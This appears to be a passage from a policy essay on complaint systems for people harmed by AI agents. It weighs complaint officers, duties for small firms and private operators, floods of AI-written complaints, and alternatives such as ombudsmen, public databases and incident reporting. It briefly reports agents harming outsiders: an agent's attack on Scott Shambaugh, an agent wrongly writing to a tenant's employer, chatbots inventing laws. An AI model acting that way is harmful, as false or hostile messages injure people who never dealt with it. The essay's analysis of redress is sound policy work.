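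The technologist Erie Meyer helped build the complaint system of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. Her paper *Complaints.gov* (Meyer, 2025) argues that small businesses would not carry an outsized burden, because companies with more customers get more complaints. This is less true of businesses that use agents, since one employee with an agent can contact 10,000 strangers in a week. The argument also leaves out fixed costs, such as writing a procedure and training an officer.

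The DSA excuses small platforms from running a complaint system, but copying that exemption would leave out most letting agencies, garages and dental practices. It would be better to base the duty on what the agent is allowed to do. A firm of any size would need an officer if its agent contacted outsiders about named people or moved their money, but a bakery whose agent only drafts menus would not. Small firms could share an officer through a trade association, as companies already share legal representatives under the DSA. The vendor could build the complaint form and the automatic pause once for all its customers.

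### What about private operators?

A private person's agent can do the same harm as a company's, as the attack on Scott Shambaugh showed. But it would be unreasonable to make someone who uses an agent to split the cost of a holiday house appoint an officer and publish reports. Private operators could have a much lighter duty to stay reachable, stop the agent when someone credibly complains, and correct false statements. Similarly, drivers must stop and identify themselves after an accident, but they don't need a complaints department.

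If agents had identifiers and hosts forwarded complaints, operators would not need to publish a name or home address. The duty would not work against people who hide well, but it would help with the many who are merely careless. For example, a hobbyist who soon learns that their agent has insulted a stranger will often delete the post.

### Would machines flood the officer with complaints?

British letting agents already report that tenants who used to phone or send a short message now send long AI-written complaints, some of them groundless, according to Partington (2026), *AI fuelling rise in overblown and inaccurate tenant complaints, agents warn*. Letting agents have an interest in saying so, but ombudsmen describe something similar. The Property Ombudsman, which covers letting agents, finds real evidence harder to spot among inaccurate and repetitive material, according to The Negotiator's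 *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. It was receiving over 50% more complaints than a year earlier, although other causes may explain much of that.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes between customers and financial firms, has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. A chatbot can write such a reply in minutes, but an investigator reading at two minutes a page needs nearly seven hours to get through it. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the equivalent Australian body received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% in a year. The article blames AI for irrelevant and inaccurate material, but the figures do not show how many of the extra complaints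 came from chatbots.

AI also helps people who would otherwise not complain. The British service, quoted by Which?, says AI can make complaining easier for vulnerable and neurodivergent customers. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received 54% more complaints in 2025, and her office said that chatbots were sending more people to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She opened 19% more inquiries, which suggests that some of the extra complaints had substance. It would also be unfair to let the agency send demands by machine but require Marta to write her answer by hand.

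A short form would spare the officer most of the reading. Marta needs to give only the reference number, the incorrect statement and any proof of payment, and the officer could ignore everything beyond two pages. Rules like the DSA's on suspending people who repeatedly file unfounded complaints could deal with persistent abuse, if someone outside the company could review the suspensions.

Fees could deter claims companies without deterring individuals. Since April 2025, professional representatives have paid the British service £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, while banks pay nothing for the first three complaints against them, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. The service received 47,300 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, 31% fewer than a year before. Part of that drop may have come from the end of a wave of claims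 about a few products, not from the fee. Complaints about car finance fell from 76,200 to 37,700 over the financial year, and those about credit cards fell from 60,400 to 22,800, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

### Would the officer merely sign what the software decided?

This is the most serious objection, because a company can easily obtain an officer's signature and use it to make the officer a scapegoat. The AI Act does not prevent this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that Article 26(2) requires deployers only to assign oversight to competent people. The officer who rejected Marta's complaint could be competent and still have read only the agent's summary.

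The duty should therefore require the officer to check the original record, such as the bank statement, and state in the decision what she checked. An inspector could then test her work by adding a few complaints with known answers to her caseload. If she approves 19 out of 20 rejections that the inspector has deliberately made wrong, she is approving rejections without properly reviewing them. Companies that handle thousands of complaints could run such tests every month. For a six-person agency, review by the outside body would be more realistic.

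In a small firm, the officer may also be the owner who chose the agent and wants the rent. That makes her less impartial than an employee protected from dismissal, but she can stop the agent and pay compensation, which the employee who admitted Air Canada's mistake to Jake Moffatt apparently could not do.

A human review after the event is not enough for agents that act very fast. India's guidelines cite high-speed trading, where people cannot usefully check each decision, and suggest automatic circuit breakers instead. The letting agency could set one to stop its agent if the agent tried to write to more than three employers in a day.

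### What could replace an officer, or support one?

Researchers and officials have suggested other ways to help people harmed by AI. They would do quite different things for Marta.

| Measure | Stops the agent quickly? | Corrects the message? | Pays her? | Reveals a pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability and insurance | No | Not directly | Yes, if she claims | To insurers |
| Independent ombudsman | Rarely | Can order it | If it has the power | If it publishes its cases |
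| Public complaint database | No | If the company responds | Sometimes | Yes |
| State hotline | No | No | No | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |

Strict liability would make the agency pay for the agent's mistakes even if it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether to impose it, warning that companies would avoid using agents if they could not manage or insure the risk, and that courts would struggle to trace who was responsible. The warning about tracing supports the agent registration system their paper promotes, which would meet that need. The concern about insurance is reasonable, though, because insurers have little experience of what agents' mistakes cost.

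Under strict liability, the letting agency would owe €5,000 a year if its ten annual mistakes cost the victims €500 each on average. An employee could approve all 480 outside messages in 16 hours, at two minutes each, which would cost about €480 at €30 an hour. A sensible owner would pay for the approvals. But if only one victim in 20 claimed, the agency would owe €250 and could save money by letting the mistakes continue. An easy complaint process would make strict liability more effective because more victims would claim.

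In 2022, researchers proposed an independent ombudsman for AI who would resolve disputes and keep a public record of incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022). Britain's financial ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the year to March 2026, which shows that an ombudsman can work on a large scale, but it deals with one industry, whereas agents work in all of them. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reports that 28 of Belgium's many separate ombudsman services warned in October that people trapped by chatbots and rigid websites often give up on their rights. An ombudsman would suit the outside appeal in Marta's case but would be too slow for the pause, which has to come from whoever controls the agent.

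Meyer's proposal for a public database has the best evidence behind it. Her site, Complaints.gov, would send each complaint to the right American authority and publish it without personal details. By her count, at least 176 federal and state agencies take consumer complaints, and only the CFPB publishes them individually. The CFPB forwards complaints to companies, which have about two weeks to respond. In 2024 it processed about 2.7 million complaints, and companies returned at least $93.5 million to the people who complained.

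That is only about $34 per complaint, but many people want an error fixed rather than money. Meyer gives the example of a borrower whom a credit agency has recorded as dead. Publishing complaints also reveals problems that nobody thought to ask about. The CFPB had no category for AI, but Meyer could find stories of customers stuck with bots by searching the complaints for the word "human".

Marta could not use the CFPB's current process, because the company first confirms that the complainant is its customer. A database also depends on the government continuing to run it, and in October 2025 the CFPB's acting director said he wanted to close the agency within months.

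In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (2026), the law lecturer Kevin Frazier proposes a lighter measure, a shared hotline where people report good and bad experiences with AI. American state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, would run it. Frazier accepts that callers may not be representative of the public and that staff would have to weed out fake reports. Officials could use the reports to decide where to look, but the hotline would not require the letting agency to answer Marta.

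Compulsory incident reporting covers harms that victims do not notice, such as the intrusion at Services Australia. India's telecoms regulator proposed a version on 30 October (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026). It would require telecom companies to report serious AI incidents (EconoTimes, *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities*, 2026). India's AI guidelines also recommend a national database of incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties.

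The guidelines rightly keep that database separate from complaint channels. A company will be more honest about its mistakes if reporting them does not lead to punishment, whereas Marta needs a decision that can go against it. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that collecting reports does nothing by itself for people already harmed, who also need ways to contest decisions and seek compensation. The two systems could still share facts. If the agency's officer finds that the agent misreads payment references, she could report the fault without naming Marta, and the vendor's other customers could check their own tenants before their agents write to anyone's employer.
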